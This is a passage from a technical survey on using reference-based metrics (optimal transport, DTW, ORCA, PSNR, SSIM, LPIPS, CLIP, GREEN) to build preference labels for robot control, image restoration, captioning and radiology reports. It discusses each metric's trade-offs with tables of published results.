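|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Conventional reward model | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| MVP, further trained on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| R3M | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| ResNet-18 trained on photographs | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| MVP | −0.10 | 0.08 |

Robots trained with RAPL succeeded in about 70% of attempts on the first task and 65% on the second, close to robots trained on the hidden formula. None of the other robots got much beyond 10%. With fewer rankings, RAPL's success on the first task fell gradually, to about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25.

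Tian and colleagues relate the failures to each encoder's earlier training. MVP learned to fill in hidden parts of video frames, which requires capturing visual detail without having to distinguish which details matter. Another encoder, TCC, learned to match up the stages of 500 demonstrations, so its distances mainly reflect progress towards the goal. With TCC, pushing one block towards the goal earns a reward even if the other stays behind. The conventional reward model had a different problem. A map of the image areas that influenced it showed that it depended heavily on the robot arm and the background, while RAPL depended on the blocks and the goal.

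An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the task and scored well on the hidden formula, which includes the distance between the blocks, so the other robots' low success rates don't show that they couldn't move blocks. In a simpler two-dimensional version of the task, Tian and colleagues removed the preference for keeping the blocks together, and TCC eventually did about as well as RAPL. Its distances were good enough for getting objects to a goal, but not for a user who also cared how they got there.

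### Handles, rims and bags of chips

In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, the extended version, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) used RAPL to build preference data for a real robot arm. They trained a starting model on 100 demonstrations per task, which showed several ways of doing the task. The user then ranked only 20 sets of the model's attempts. RAPL learned its distances from these rankings, and a program used those distances to label 200 more comparisons for DPO. Collecting 200 rankings from a person takes about a day per task.

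The starting model could already do the tasks, but often in ways the user disliked. It put its gripper inside a cup of water, squeezed a bag of chips in the middle, and picked up a fork by the tines or dropped it from too high. After training, the user watched the robot in 15 random setups per task and graded each attempt as good or bad. The table gives the share of good attempts.

| Labels for DPO | Cup | Fork | Chips |
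|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| R3M distances | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MVP distances | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| TCC distances | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Reward model from 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Reward model from 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| RAPL from 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 rankings made by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Each figure comes from 15 attempts, so a difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, and RAPL's lead over the hand-made rankings on two tasks means little. The gap between RAPL and R3M is much larger. Both used optimal transport and DPO but used different encoders to produce the labels. On the chips task, R3M labels made the robot behave worse by the user's standards than it had before any preference training. An encoder will represent a gripper at the edge of a bag much like one at the middle unless its training made that difference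 matter.

### Three ways to line up two videos

RAPL did not need to account for the order of events because a single image could show whether the robot was doing what its users wanted. Two blocks far apart, or a gripper inside a cup, look wrong at any moment. In other tasks, such as the example of the car and the pedestrian, order matters, and plain optimal transport does not account for it.

Suppose a robot should pick up a dirty cup, hold it under a tap and put it on a rack. The demonstration has three images, one per step, and each attempt has six. Two images are at distance 0 if they show the same step and at distance 1 otherwise. In attempt A, the robot skips the tap. In attempt B, it does all three steps but first takes a detour around a bottle, which gives three images unlike any in the demonstration. In attempt C, it puts the cup on the rack before taking it to the tap.

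| Attempt | Temporal optimal transport (distance) | DTW (distance) | ORCA (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hand, hand, hand, rack, rack, rack | 0.33 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B: hand, detour, detour, detour, tap, rack | 0.50 | 3 | 1 |
| C: hand, hand, rack, rack, tap, tap | 0 | 3 | 0.1 |

Temporal optimal transport is the remedy that Fu and colleagues propose. It allows an image to match only those demonstration images that come at about the same time. Each step of the demonstration here has to take two of the six images, and the window allows a shift of one step. In attempt A, two images have to match the missing tap, at a cost of 2/6. In attempt C the window is wide enough for the tap and the rack to change places at no cost. A window with no shift at all would raise C's distance to 0.67. (The full method also averages each comparison over three successive images, which adds some information about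 order and which the table leaves out.)

The window rests on the assumption that the robot moves about as fast as the demonstrator. Fu and colleagues tested this by speeding up the demonstrations. On a basketball task, success fell from 94.4% at the original speed to 91.8% at double speed and 43.8% at four times the speed. The window was clearly useful when the speeds matched, with temporal optimal transport averaging 61.1% success over nine tasks, against 35.5% for the better of two versions of the plain method.

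Dynamic time warping (DTW), an older technique from speech recognition, stretches and compresses time instead. Each image of one video has to match at least one image of the other, the matches can't go backwards, and the first images have to match each other, as do the last. The distance is the sum of the differences between matched images, using the matching that makes this sum smallest. A pause adds nothing to the distance if it looks like a step of the demonstration, but each image of a detour does. That is why attempt B, the only one that cleans the cup and puts it away, is farther from the demonstration than attempt A.

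Some versions relax the requirement that the videos match at both ends. The version in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (2025) lets part of one video go unmatched at the beginning or end. If that video is the demonstration, an attempt that only picks up the cup can get a perfect score.

Ordered coverage (ORCA), which Huey and colleagues proposed in 2025, measures whether the robot has gone through all the steps in order. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, give the calculation. Let $d(t,j)$ be the distance between image $t$ of the attempt and step $j$ of a demonstration with $J$ steps. Then

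$$P_{t,j} = e^{-\lambda d(t,j)}, \qquad C_{t,j} = \max\big(C_{t-1,j},\; C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\big), \qquad S_t = C_{t,J-1}\,P_{t,J}$$

$P_{t,j}$ is close to 1 when the image looks like step $j$. The coverage $C_{t,j}$ measures how well the attempt has followed the first $j$ steps in order so far, and it cannot fall. The score $S_t$ multiplies the coverage of all steps before the last by the current image's similarity to the last step. The table uses $\lambda = 2.3$, so a distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.1. Attempt A ends with a score of 0.1 because it never covers the tap. Attempt C covers the hand and the tap but ends away from the rack. Attempt B gets the full score of 1.

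Written out, the formula is closer to DTW than it looks. The logarithm of $S_t$ is $-\lambda$ times a sum of distances, one for each step of the demonstration, with the best-fitting images chosen in order. DTW adds a cost for every image of the attempt, whereas ORCA adds one only for every step of the demonstration, so detours are free. Skipping a step still has a finite price. If an attempt does all three steps but looks slightly different at each, at a distance of 0.4, its score is 0.06, below the 0.1 of the attempt that skips the tap. (Luu and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ to the distances they observe, so the exact trade-off varies.)

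### Scoring progress

Luu and colleagues compared the three methods in one pipeline, Progress-Guided Preference Generation, on five simulated tasks. The robot raises a cube in Lift, moves a can to a bin in Can, and puts a square nut on a rod in Square. In Transport, two arms pass a hammer between them, and in Tool Hang, one arm assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it. For each task, they trained a starting model to about 40% success and recorded 500 of its attempts. They added 80 to 120 human demonstrations, took short segments from all these recordings, and labelled pairs of segments by how close each segment was to a set of demonstrations. The training loss has the same form as the DPO loss.

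Labelling segments instead of whole attempts creates a problem for ORCA, because each image's score measures everything the robot has achieved since the attempt began. Adding up the scores in a segment, the obvious method, therefore also counts progress made before that segment. Suppose two segments have 100 images each. In the first, the robot has nearly finished the task and does nothing, so its score stays at 0.9. In the second, it completes most of the task, and its score rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.8. The sums are 90 and 45, so the program would label the idle segment as preferred.

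Marginal scoring counts only the change in the score from one image to the next. Over a segment of $L$ images, everything in between cancels:

$$R = \sum_{k=t+1}^{t+L} (S_k - S_{k-1}) = S_{t+L} - S_t$$

The idle segment now gets 0 and the productive one 0.7. Luu and colleagues also drop pairs whose scores are too close. Raising the threshold made the remaining labels more accurate. At 0.95, nearly all the labels were right, but so few pairs remained that the trained robot did much worse.

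| Labels | Lift | Can | Square | Transport | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal optimal transport | 20.7 | 58.7 | 62.7 | 36.7 | 32.0 |
| The same, marginal | 82.0 | 72.0 | 51.3 | 43.3 | 41.3 |
| DTW | 90.7 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 45.3 | 30.0 |
| The same, marginal | 80.0 | 78.0 | 62.7 | 38.7 | 31.3 |
| ORCA | 32.0 | 70.7 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 41.3 |
| The same, marginal | 96.7 | 89.3 | 72.0 | 58.7 | 56.0 |

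The success rates are averages over three training runs with 50 attempts each. The starting model for Lift succeeded 44.0% of the time. Labels from temporal optimal transport cut this by more than half, and labels from plain ORCA also lowered it. DTW labels roughly doubled it. All three sets of labels came from the same kind of recordings and the same demonstrations.

ORCA with marginal scoring had the highest average, 74.5% against 61.7% for plain DTW. On Square the two performed about the same, at 72.0% and 72.7%, and DTW varied less between runs.

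Marginal scoring raised ORCA's result on Lift by 65 points, almost as much as the difference between the best and worst of the three plain methods. It helped ORCA on every task but lowered DTW's results on three of five. One likely reason is that subtraction suits a running total, which ORCA provides and the others do not. That can't fully explain the pattern, because marginal scoring also raised temporal optimal transport on Lift from 20.7% to 82.0%. The minimum gap may also play a part. Luu and colleagues list thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6, which suit a score between 0 and 1, and it is unclear how they adapted them to distances on other scales.

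The human demonstrations in the pairs were also important. When Luu and colleagues built pairs only from the model's own attempts, still scored with marginal ORCA, success on Lift was 32.7%, below the starting model. Success on Can and Square was 64.7% and 51.3%, better than the starting models but well short of the results with demonstrations. The metric therefore seems to have helped on Lift mainly by picking out good human segments. Simply imitating the demonstrations and all of the model's attempts brought little improvement, so the labels also contributed to the gains.

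The method also worked on GR00T N1.7, a much larger robot model with three billion parameters. For this model, Luu and colleagues compared only segments that began at about the same level of progress. With five demonstrations and 20 recorded attempts for each of ten tasks, average success rose from 50.5% to 72.1%. Imitating the demonstrations and the successful attempts gave 64.8%. On one task, putting two pots on a stove, none of the 20 recorded attempts had succeeded, and neither method solved it.

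### What the winning metric favours

Marginal ORCA rests on the assumption that a good robot makes steady progress, and Luu and colleagues name tasks that need strategic backtracking as a limitation. By their formula, the score drops when the robot moves away from the final state, although they describe it as never falling. Only the coverage $C$ never falls. Suppose a hook jams halfway into its hole. A robot that keeps pushing makes no progress and scores 0, while one that pulls the hook out to try again may score below 0. If the gap is large enough to pass the threshold, the program labels the useless pushing as preferred.

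This happens only if the segment ends before the second try succeeds, because everything between the first and last image cancels out. Segment length therefore determines how long a setback the robot may accept. On Square, success was 54.3% with segments of 100 images, 71.3% with 150 and 72.0% with 200. Luu and colleagues suggest that short segments capture only trivial movements. Unfinished recoveries might also explain some of the lower success with short segments, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

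The metric also rewards speed. ORCA alone gives slow and fast robots the same final score, but with marginal scoring, a robot working at half speed makes about half the progress in a fixed-length segment. It will tend to lose the comparison, even if it moves slowly to avoid spilling something. The choice of references also favors speed, because Luu and colleagues used the 10 to 40 shortest demonstrations for each task. Many of their demonstrations come from people of mixed skill, so this probably removes some fumbling, but it may also remove careful work.

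Each segment gets its highest score across the demonstrations. Averaging the scores instead lowered success from 96.7% to 90.7% on Lift and from 72.0% to 52.7% on Square. If one person picks up the nut from the left and another from the right, a robot that does either should not lose points for failing to do both. Taking the maximum avoids that penalty and also lets a robot follow one person at first and another later. However, it also means that a single bad demonstration can let a bad habit score well. If one of 40 people grabbed the cup by the rim, a robot that does so can score as well as one that uses the handle.

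### Doing the task and doing it the preferred way

Every user wants the robot in Lift to raise the cube, so labels from temporal optimal transport are bad by any user's standard when they produce a robot that fails four times out of five. The starting model could already pick up the cup and the bag of chips, and the labels mainly affected how it did so. Users might disagree about that, since some might not mind the robot putting its gripper in the cup.

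An encoder can be good at measuring progress on a task and still miss how a user wants it done, as R3M shows. In the experiments with marginal ORCA, R3M did best of three encoders, with 96.7% on Lift and 72.0% on Square. VC-1, also made for robots, did about as well on Lift (96.0%) but reached only 52.7% on Square, and SigLIP 2, a general encoder for images and text, reached 68.7% and 42.7%. Yet labels based on R3M distances made the real robot handle forks and bags of chips worse by its user's standards. The comparison is loose because the two studies differ in their robots, tasks and alignment methods. But R3M was trained partly to tell apart moments of a video by time, which is useful for measuring progress and of little use for judging whether a bag should be held by its edge.

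*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) studies robots that are instructed to follow preferences about how to do a task, such as where to grasp an object. Further training on demonstrations of a new task that weren't labelled with these preferences made the robots more successful at the task but less likely to follow the preferences. The paper proposes using a recogniser, trained on labelled demonstrations of other tasks, to add the missing labels. With several preferences at once, robots trained this way followed them 93.8% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the baselines.

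Success rates on the five simulated tasks cannot show this kind of trade-off. A robot that slams the can into the bin counts the same as one that sets it down gently, so two metrics with equal success rates, like DTW and marginal ORCA on Square, may still have led the robot to do the task in different ways.

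## Images: closeness to the original, realism and typical captions

In image restoration, a model turns a small, blurred or noisy photograph into a sharp one. Developers make the training data by degrading good photographs, so the original serves as the reference. Many different sharp images could produce the same degraded one, so the model has to make up whatever the input lacks. The output should be close to the original and look like a real photograph, but these goals often conflict, and the metric used to label the candidates sets the balance between them. Image captioning involves a similar choice between saying what most people would say about a picture and saying what distinguishes it from others.

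### Three distances between images

The simplest distance is pixel error, the squared difference in brightness at each pixel, averaged over the image. Researchers usually report it as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is $10 \log_{10}(1/\text{error})$ decibels. A PSNR three decibels higher means half the error.

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang et al. (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced, compares small windows of the two images after adjusting for brightness and contrast:

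$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two windows. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Two identical windows score 1.

Suppose the reference is a row of fine stripes with pixel values 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 and so on.

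| Candidate | Pixels | Squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter stripes | 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Flat grey | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Stripes moved by one pixel | 0.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.16 | −0.98 |

Pixel error gives the image with lighter stripes and the flat grey image the same score, although the grey one has lost the pattern. SSIM separates them clearly. But both measures rank the image with stripes shifted by one pixel last, even though most people would not notice the shift.

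Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed a learned distance, LPIPS. A network trained on another task, such as classifying photographs, processes both images. At each layer $l$ and position $p$ it produces a list of numbers, which the program scales to length one. Call these numbers $a_{l,p,c}$ for the original and $b_{l,p,c}$ for the other image. The distance is a weighted sum of squared differences, averaged over the $N_l$ positions in each layer:

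$$\text{LPIPS} = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_p \sum_c w_{l,c}^2 \big(a_{l,p,c} - b_{l,p,c}\big)^2$$

The weights $w_{l,c}$ come from human judgments. People saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and picked the one closer to the original. They often disagreed, so even a typical person would match the others' answers only 73.9% of the time. Pixel error matched people's choices 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%, while three classification networks reached 67.0% to 68.9% before the weights were adjusted. Much of the difference comes from blur, which changes pixel values little but is obvious to people.

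Zhang and colleagues also note that similarity is ambiguous in a way more data would not resolve, since a red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape. They used patches of only 64 by 64 pixels partly so that people would judge texture and colour rather than what the picture showed. LPIPS therefore reflects human judgment of fine detail and has little to do with whether two photographs show the same person.

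### Why closeness and realism conflict

Blau and Michaeli (2017) prove in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that no distance between an output and its original can entirely remove the conflict between closeness and realism. Let $X$ be the original, $Y$ the degraded image and $\hat{X}$ the model's output from $Y$. Distortion is the average distance $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})]$. Perceptual quality depends on how far the distribution of outputs $p_{\hat{X}}$ is from the distribution of real images $p_X$, regardless of which original each output came from. If this is measured by the total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$, the best possible observer can tell an output from a real image with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$.

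In a simple example, an image has one pixel, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the input is too degraded to show which.

| Output | Average squared error | Best observer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.5 half the time, otherwise 0 or 1 at random | 0.375 | 75% |
| 0 or 1 at random | 0.5 | 50% |

Grey has the smallest error but never looks real, because no real pixel is grey. A random 0 or 1 looks perfectly real but doubles the error. More generally, let $d$ be a measure of the distance between two distributions. The best realism that any method can reach with an average distortion of at most $D$ is then given by $P(D)$, the smallest achievable value of $d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$.

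Blau and Michaeli show that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows. If $d$ is convex in its second argument, as most common choices are, $P(D)$ is convex too. The curve is then steepest where distortion is lowest, so a small gain in closeness reduces realism most when the image is already close to the original.

The conflict can vanish in special cases. With absolute instead of squared error, every guess between 0 and 1 in the example has an average error of 0.5, so answering with a random 0 or 1 adds no error. But if the pixel has a 60% chance of being 1, always answering 1 gives an average error of 0.4, while matching the real proportions gives 0.48. Another theorem in the paper shows that when the input leaves doubt about the original and only one method minimises the distance, an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can make that method's outputs unrealistic.

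Perfect realism never requires more than twice the smallest achievable squared error, a loss of at most three decibels of PSNR. A method can achieve it within this limit by drawing at random from the images that could have produced the input, in proportion to their probability.

The conflict carries over to preference labels. With a single pixel, hard labels would not favour grey, because a guess of 1 is closer to the original half the time. But in a patch of 100 independent pixels, flat grey has a total squared error of 25 against every original, while a random pattern of 0s and 1s averages 50. The pattern has a lower error than grey only if more than 75 of its pixels match the original, which happens less than once in a million tries. If the candidates include blurry ones, a program that labels by pixel error will therefore teach the model to blur whatever it can't predict.

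A real model may be far enough from the limit to improve both closeness to the original and realism. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 methods for enlarging photographs, using six distances to the original and a no-reference score, which rates realism without using the original. Among the best methods, smaller distances went with worse realism, but weaker methods could improve on both. The trade-off also tended to be milder for distances that capture what an image shows. The theory now extends to compression, where *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes file size as a third quantity in the trade-off.

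### Preference pairs for restoration

In *DP²O-SR*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs for two restoration models, with 0.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. They generated 64 candidates for each of 30,000 degraded photographs by changing only the model's random starting noise. Three full-reference scores, including LPIPS, compared each candidate with the original. Six no-reference scores, computed from the candidate alone, came from networks trained on human ratings of image quality. Wu and colleagues left out PSNR and SSIM because they consider both poor measures of perceived quality.

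For each photograph, the program rescales every score so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then combines the two groups with equal weight:

$$R = \frac{0.5}{3} \sum_{\text{full-reference}} \bar{s} \;+\; \frac{0.5}{6} \sum_{\text{no-reference}} \bar{s}$$

A full-reference score thus counts twice as much as a no-reference one. Rescaling also changes how much each score counts, as it did for the robot's features. The program pairs each of the top candidates with each of the bottom ones. The small model learned best when these were the top and bottom quarter of the candidates, and the large model learned best when they were the top and bottom sixteenth. Training gives more weight to pairs with a larger gap in $R$.

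The gains were uneven despite the equal weights. On RealSR, a test set of real photographs taken at different focal lengths, the small model improved on all six no-reference scores but got worse on two of the three full-reference ones. Its PSNR fell from 23.61 to 22.49, which means about 29% more squared error. The large model's PSNR barely changed, from 23.58 to 23.49, and it improved on five of the six no-reference scores.

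In side-by-side comparisons with the starting models, participants chose the trained small model 67.5% of the time and the trained large one 69.5%. But they saw only the degraded photograph and the outputs, not the original, so they couldn't tell when a model had made up a convincing detail. Sometimes realism and accuracy improve together. In one example, the large model put a nine on two dice that showed a six before training, and got both right afterward.

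Wu and colleagues also report that full-reference scores alone gave overly smooth images and no-reference scores alone led to invented detail, but they support this only with sample pictures. Algarni and Ju (2026), in *FoA-SR*, provide the numbers. They adapted FLUX.2, an image generator with 32 billion parameters, to restoration and sampled four candidates for each of 500 degraded images. They then labelled the same candidates in three ways:

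- "Faithful" labels use 30% PSNR, 30% SSIM, 20% LPIPS and 20% DISTS, another learned distance.
- "Aesthetic" labels use four no-reference scores at 25% each.
- "Hybrid" labels use the average of the two.

The faithful and aesthetic scores gave different winners for 78.4% of the images, close to the 75% expected from two unrelated scores with four candidates. Their rank correlation was −0.03, so closeness to the original was practically unrelated to visual appeal on this model's outputs.

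Algarni and Ju trained a separate model on each set of labels. The table gives results on RealSR. They did not use TOPIQ-FR, a full-reference score, or NIMA, a no-reference one, to make the labels.

| Labels | PSNR ↑ | LPIPS ↓ | TOPIQ-FR ↑ | MUSIQ ↑ | NIMA ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.72 | 0.279 | 0.477 | 69.5 | 4.80 |
| Faithful | 24.86 | 0.250 | 0.515 | 66.6 | 4.63 |
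| Hybrid | 22.64 | 0.325 | 0.447 | 72.7 | 5.04 |
| Aesthetic | 20.91 | 0.404 | 0.412 | 73.1 | 5.15 |

The labels moved the same starting model in opposite directions, and the two scores not used to make the labels followed the same pattern as the rest. The hybrid model scored about halfway between the other two on PSNR and LPIPS but almost level with the aesthetic model on MUSIQ. Its images were more appealing than the starting model's but less close to the originals. A developer who chose equal weights as a neutral compromise would have got a model that leans towards appearance.

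The aesthetic model also seems to have given up more closeness to the original than realism requires. Its PSNR is 3.95 decibels below the faithful model's, which corresponds to roughly two and a half times the squared error, though the comparison is inexact because PSNR is an average of logarithms. By Blau and Michaeli's theorem, perfect realism requires at most twice the lowest achievable squared error, and the faithful model's error can't be below that minimum. High no-reference scores are therefore not the same as realism in the theorem's sense, and may partly reflect a preference for sharp, detailed pictures.

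Labeling images as "faithful" also requires choosing which kind of closeness to the original matters most. PSNR and SSIM together have 60% of the weight, so a candidate with accurate pixels can beat one with more accurate texture. On DIV2K, a test set of artificially degraded photographs, faithful labels raised PSNR from 18.69 to 19.63 but made LPIPS and DISTS slightly worse.

### A family archive and a forensic examiner

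Someone restoring family photographs may accept labels that favour realistic appearance for clothing but not for faces. Invented stitches in a blurred jumper improve the print and mislead nobody, but an invented nose is a problem because the picture is meant to show what a grandmother looked like. A single weighting of scores for the whole image cannot treat the jumper and the face differently.

Invented detail is a greater risk in forensic work. Suppose the last digit on a blurred number plate could equally be a 3 or an 8. A model trained for low pixel error tends to produce something in between, and the examiner can see that the digit is unreadable. A model trained for realism produces a clear 3 or a clear 8, which is wrong half the time, and nothing in the image shows that the digit was uncertain. Algarni and Ju recommend their faithful model for faces, text, documents and scientific images.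 But it is still a generator that fills in missing detail, so an examiner would do better to look at many samples for the same plate than to trust one.

*GDPO-SR* (2026) combines PSNR with two no-reference scores and weights them according to how much of each image is smooth and how much is detailed. *RefReward-SR* (2026) relies mainly on a reward model that scores candidates against the low-resolution input, and adds LPIPS and a no-reference quality score. Scoring against the input penalises invented detail less than scoring against the original, because a blurred digit on a number plate can match both a 3 and an 8.

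### Captions people usually write

Caption metrics usually compare a candidate with reference sentences that people wrote about the same picture. CIDEr, a standard metric, counts the word sequences that the candidate shares with the references and gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the dataset. A candidate scores best by including what several people mentioned. A correct detail that nobody mentioned doesn't raise the score and can lower it.

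Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, compared CIDEr with a reward that scores a caption against the picture instead of against human reference captions. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on pictures and captions from the web so that matching ones get similar embeddings. The reward is 2.5 times the cosine between the picture and caption embeddings, or zero if the cosine is negative. Cho and colleagues used the rewards directly in reinforcement learning, without preference pairs.

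The table shows how often a search program ranked the right picture first when given the caption. It also shows what share of the words in human notes on background, objects and relations appeared in the captions.

| Reward | CIDEr | Picture found first | Background | Objects | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 110.3 | 21.8% | 11.6% | 13.0% | 19.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9% | 13.1% | 23.1% | 22.4% |
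| CIDEr and CLIP | 124.6 | 24.4% | 13.0% | 23.4% | 21.7% |
| CLIP | 11.2 | 42.5% | 20.8% | 26.4% | 24.9% |
| CLIP and grammar | 71.0 | 35.8% | 21.8% | 25.5% | 27.5% |

Captions from the model trained with CLIP as the reward identified their pictures better than human captions did (42.5% against 29.5%). This comparison favours CLIP because the search program also used a CLIP model. The word counts are more independent evidence. The largest gain over CIDEr was for the background, which people tend to leave out of short captions.

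Training with the CLIP reward made the captions ungrammatical. For a street scene, the model trained on CIDEr wrote "a group of people riding bikes down a city street". The one trained on CLIP mentioned a restaurant and a blue advertisement but ended with "outside a red brick building motion stance p". CLIP learned to match captions with pictures, not to judge grammar, so stray words barely lower its score. The word counts do not penalise them either. Cho and colleagues therefore trained CLIP's text encoder to recognise captions with repeated, missing or shuffled words, and added a grammar score to the reward. The new caption for the street scene was grammatical and included a blue sign, which none of the five human captions mentioned.

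Simply adding the CLIP reward to CIDEr changed very little, probably because CIDEr scores vary more from caption to caption and so dominate the sum. The tilt of the cup dominated in much the same way when the robot's deviation was measured in metres.

Ten annotators per question compared captions for 50 pictures. Overall, they preferred the captions from the model trained on CLIP with the grammar score to those from the CIDEr model in 51.0% of comparisons and the reverse in 30.8%, with the rest tied. The gap was widest for the background, at 53.9% to 25.4%. The CLIP model's lead was smaller against the model trained only by imitation, at 49.0% to 41.8%. Training on CIDEr may therefore have made captions less appealing even as it raised their CIDEr score, although nobody compared the CIDEr and imitation models directly. The annotators did not rate the CLIP model trained without the grammar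 score.

A preferred caption isn't necessarily the better one for a given use. Image search requires details that distinguish one street from another. A blind reader may want the main event first, which the sentence about people on bikes provides.

### A distance trained on what people agree about

Later work tested how well CLIP's embeddings match human judgments of whole images. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make 100,000 sets of three pictures. The pictures in each set came from the same prompt and might show, for example, a dog in different poses, colours or layouts. People chose which of two pictures was more similar to the third. The researchers dropped a set as soon as anyone disagreed, and had dropped about 19% after the second vote. About 20,000 sets remained, with an average of seven unanimous votes each.

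They then joined three encoders (CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO) and adjusted them slightly so that distances between embeddings matched the votes. The result is DreamSim. On sets held back from training, the distances agreed with people as follows:

| Distance | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| PSNR | 57.1% |
| SSIM | 57.3% |
| LPIPS | 70.7% |
| CLIP | 83.1% |
| DINO | 90.1% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% |

These figures are not comparable with the 60-odd percent in the LPIPS study, which kept the cases where people disagreed. DreamSim reproduces judgments that nearly everyone shares. Its training data includes no cases like the red circle and the blue one, where people can reasonably differ.

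Fu and colleagues also tested which image changes affect DreamSim's choices. Replacing the colours and textures of the main object with noise had more effect than doing the same to the background, and mirroring the reference picture had the least. DreamSim depends more on foreground objects and less on overall colour than LPIPS does, but more on colour than DINO and OpenCLIP do. After training, the adjusted encoders were worse at matching people's judgments about which kinds of things are alike, such as whether a kitchen is more like a beach or a giraffe.

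A metric that tolerates small differences in texture could be useful for restoration. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared DreamSim, LPIPS and DISTS on pairs of crops from the same texture, which people see as alike although their pixels don't line up. DreamSim was the most consistent at rating two real crops as closer than a real crop and a generated one. Labels from such a metric might let the model invent the stitches of the jumper. It is much less certain that they would also protect the grandmother's face, since fewer than 0.5% of DreamSim's training images show human faces.

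## Chest X-ray reports: clinical errors or similar wording

A radiologist's report also describes a picture, but doctors use it to decide on treatment, so a missing detail can harm a patient. Hospitals hold large archives of X-rays with their reports. MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from an emergency department, contains more than 200,000 reports. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used these as references because paying radiologists to compare model outputs on this scale would cost too much.

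For each X-ray, they sampled four reports from a model, scored each against the radiologist's report, and paired the highest-scoring report with the lowest. They built one set of pairs with BERTScore, using a small encoder that had no special training on medical text, and the other with GREEN, in which a language model counts clinical errors. They then trained CheXagent, which has 8 billion parameters, on each set using DPO and four related methods. For the newer and stronger CheXagent-2, which has 3 billion parameters, they used only DPO.

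### How GREEN counts errors

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model to compare a candidate with a reference and list the findings that match. It also lists errors of six types:

- a finding that the reference does not contain
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier image that the reference does not make
- a missing comparison with an earlier image

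The model sorts the errors into clinically significant and insignificant ones. With $m$ matched findings and $e$ significant errors of any type, the score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{m}{m + e}$$

or zero if nothing matches. Insignificant errors do not count. The paper describes significant errors as those that could change a clinical decision, but the prompt never defines the term. Ostmeier and colleagues trained their model on GPT-4's answers to this prompt for 100,000 pairs of reports, so GREEN inherits GPT-4's idea of what is significant. The prompt also asks for an evaluation of only those findings that appear in both reports, which contradicts the first two error types.

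In one of their examples, the reference report describes faint infiltrates (cloudy areas) in the "upper middle" right lung field, while the candidate report describes subpleural infiltrates in the "upper dorsal" field. GPT-4 counted the change of location as a significant error, did not mention the change from faint to subpleural, and listed three matched findings, which gives a score of 3/4.

All significant errors have the same weight. Suppose an X-ray shows a pneumothorax (air that has leaked out around the lung, sometimes an emergency), a normal heart, a clear left lung and no fluid. Candidate A omits the pneumothorax but gets the other three findings right, so it scores 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Candidate B gets the pneumothorax, the heart and the left lung right, but reports a little fluid that is not there and refers to an earlier image that the reference does not mention. If the language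 model classifies both errors as significant, B scores 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6, and the program labels A as preferred even though it omits the pneumothorax.

GREEN still tracks radiologists' judgments better than BERTScore does. Six radiologists counted the errors in 200 candidate reports, and the rank correlation with their counts was 0.63 for GREEN, 0.49 for BERTScore and 0.35 for BLEU. Ostmeier and colleagues also ran a test closer to preference labelling, in which two radiologists viewed 100 X-rays and picked the better of two candidate reports for each. Where the radiologists agreed, GREEN picked the same report 62% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 75%, so it just includes the 50% expected by chance. The researchers did not test BERTScore on these choices.

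Developers have since used GREEN beyond X-rays. In *μ² Tokenizer*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) used it to build DPO pairs for CT scans and raised their model's GREEN score from 0.384 to 0.429 on one dataset. GREEN is probably less accurate on CT reports. When Ostmeier and colleagues tried it on 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports, with about nine significant errors per pair, its error count was off by five on average. Training GREEN on other kinds of scan reduced that average to three.

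### Reports that repeat themselves

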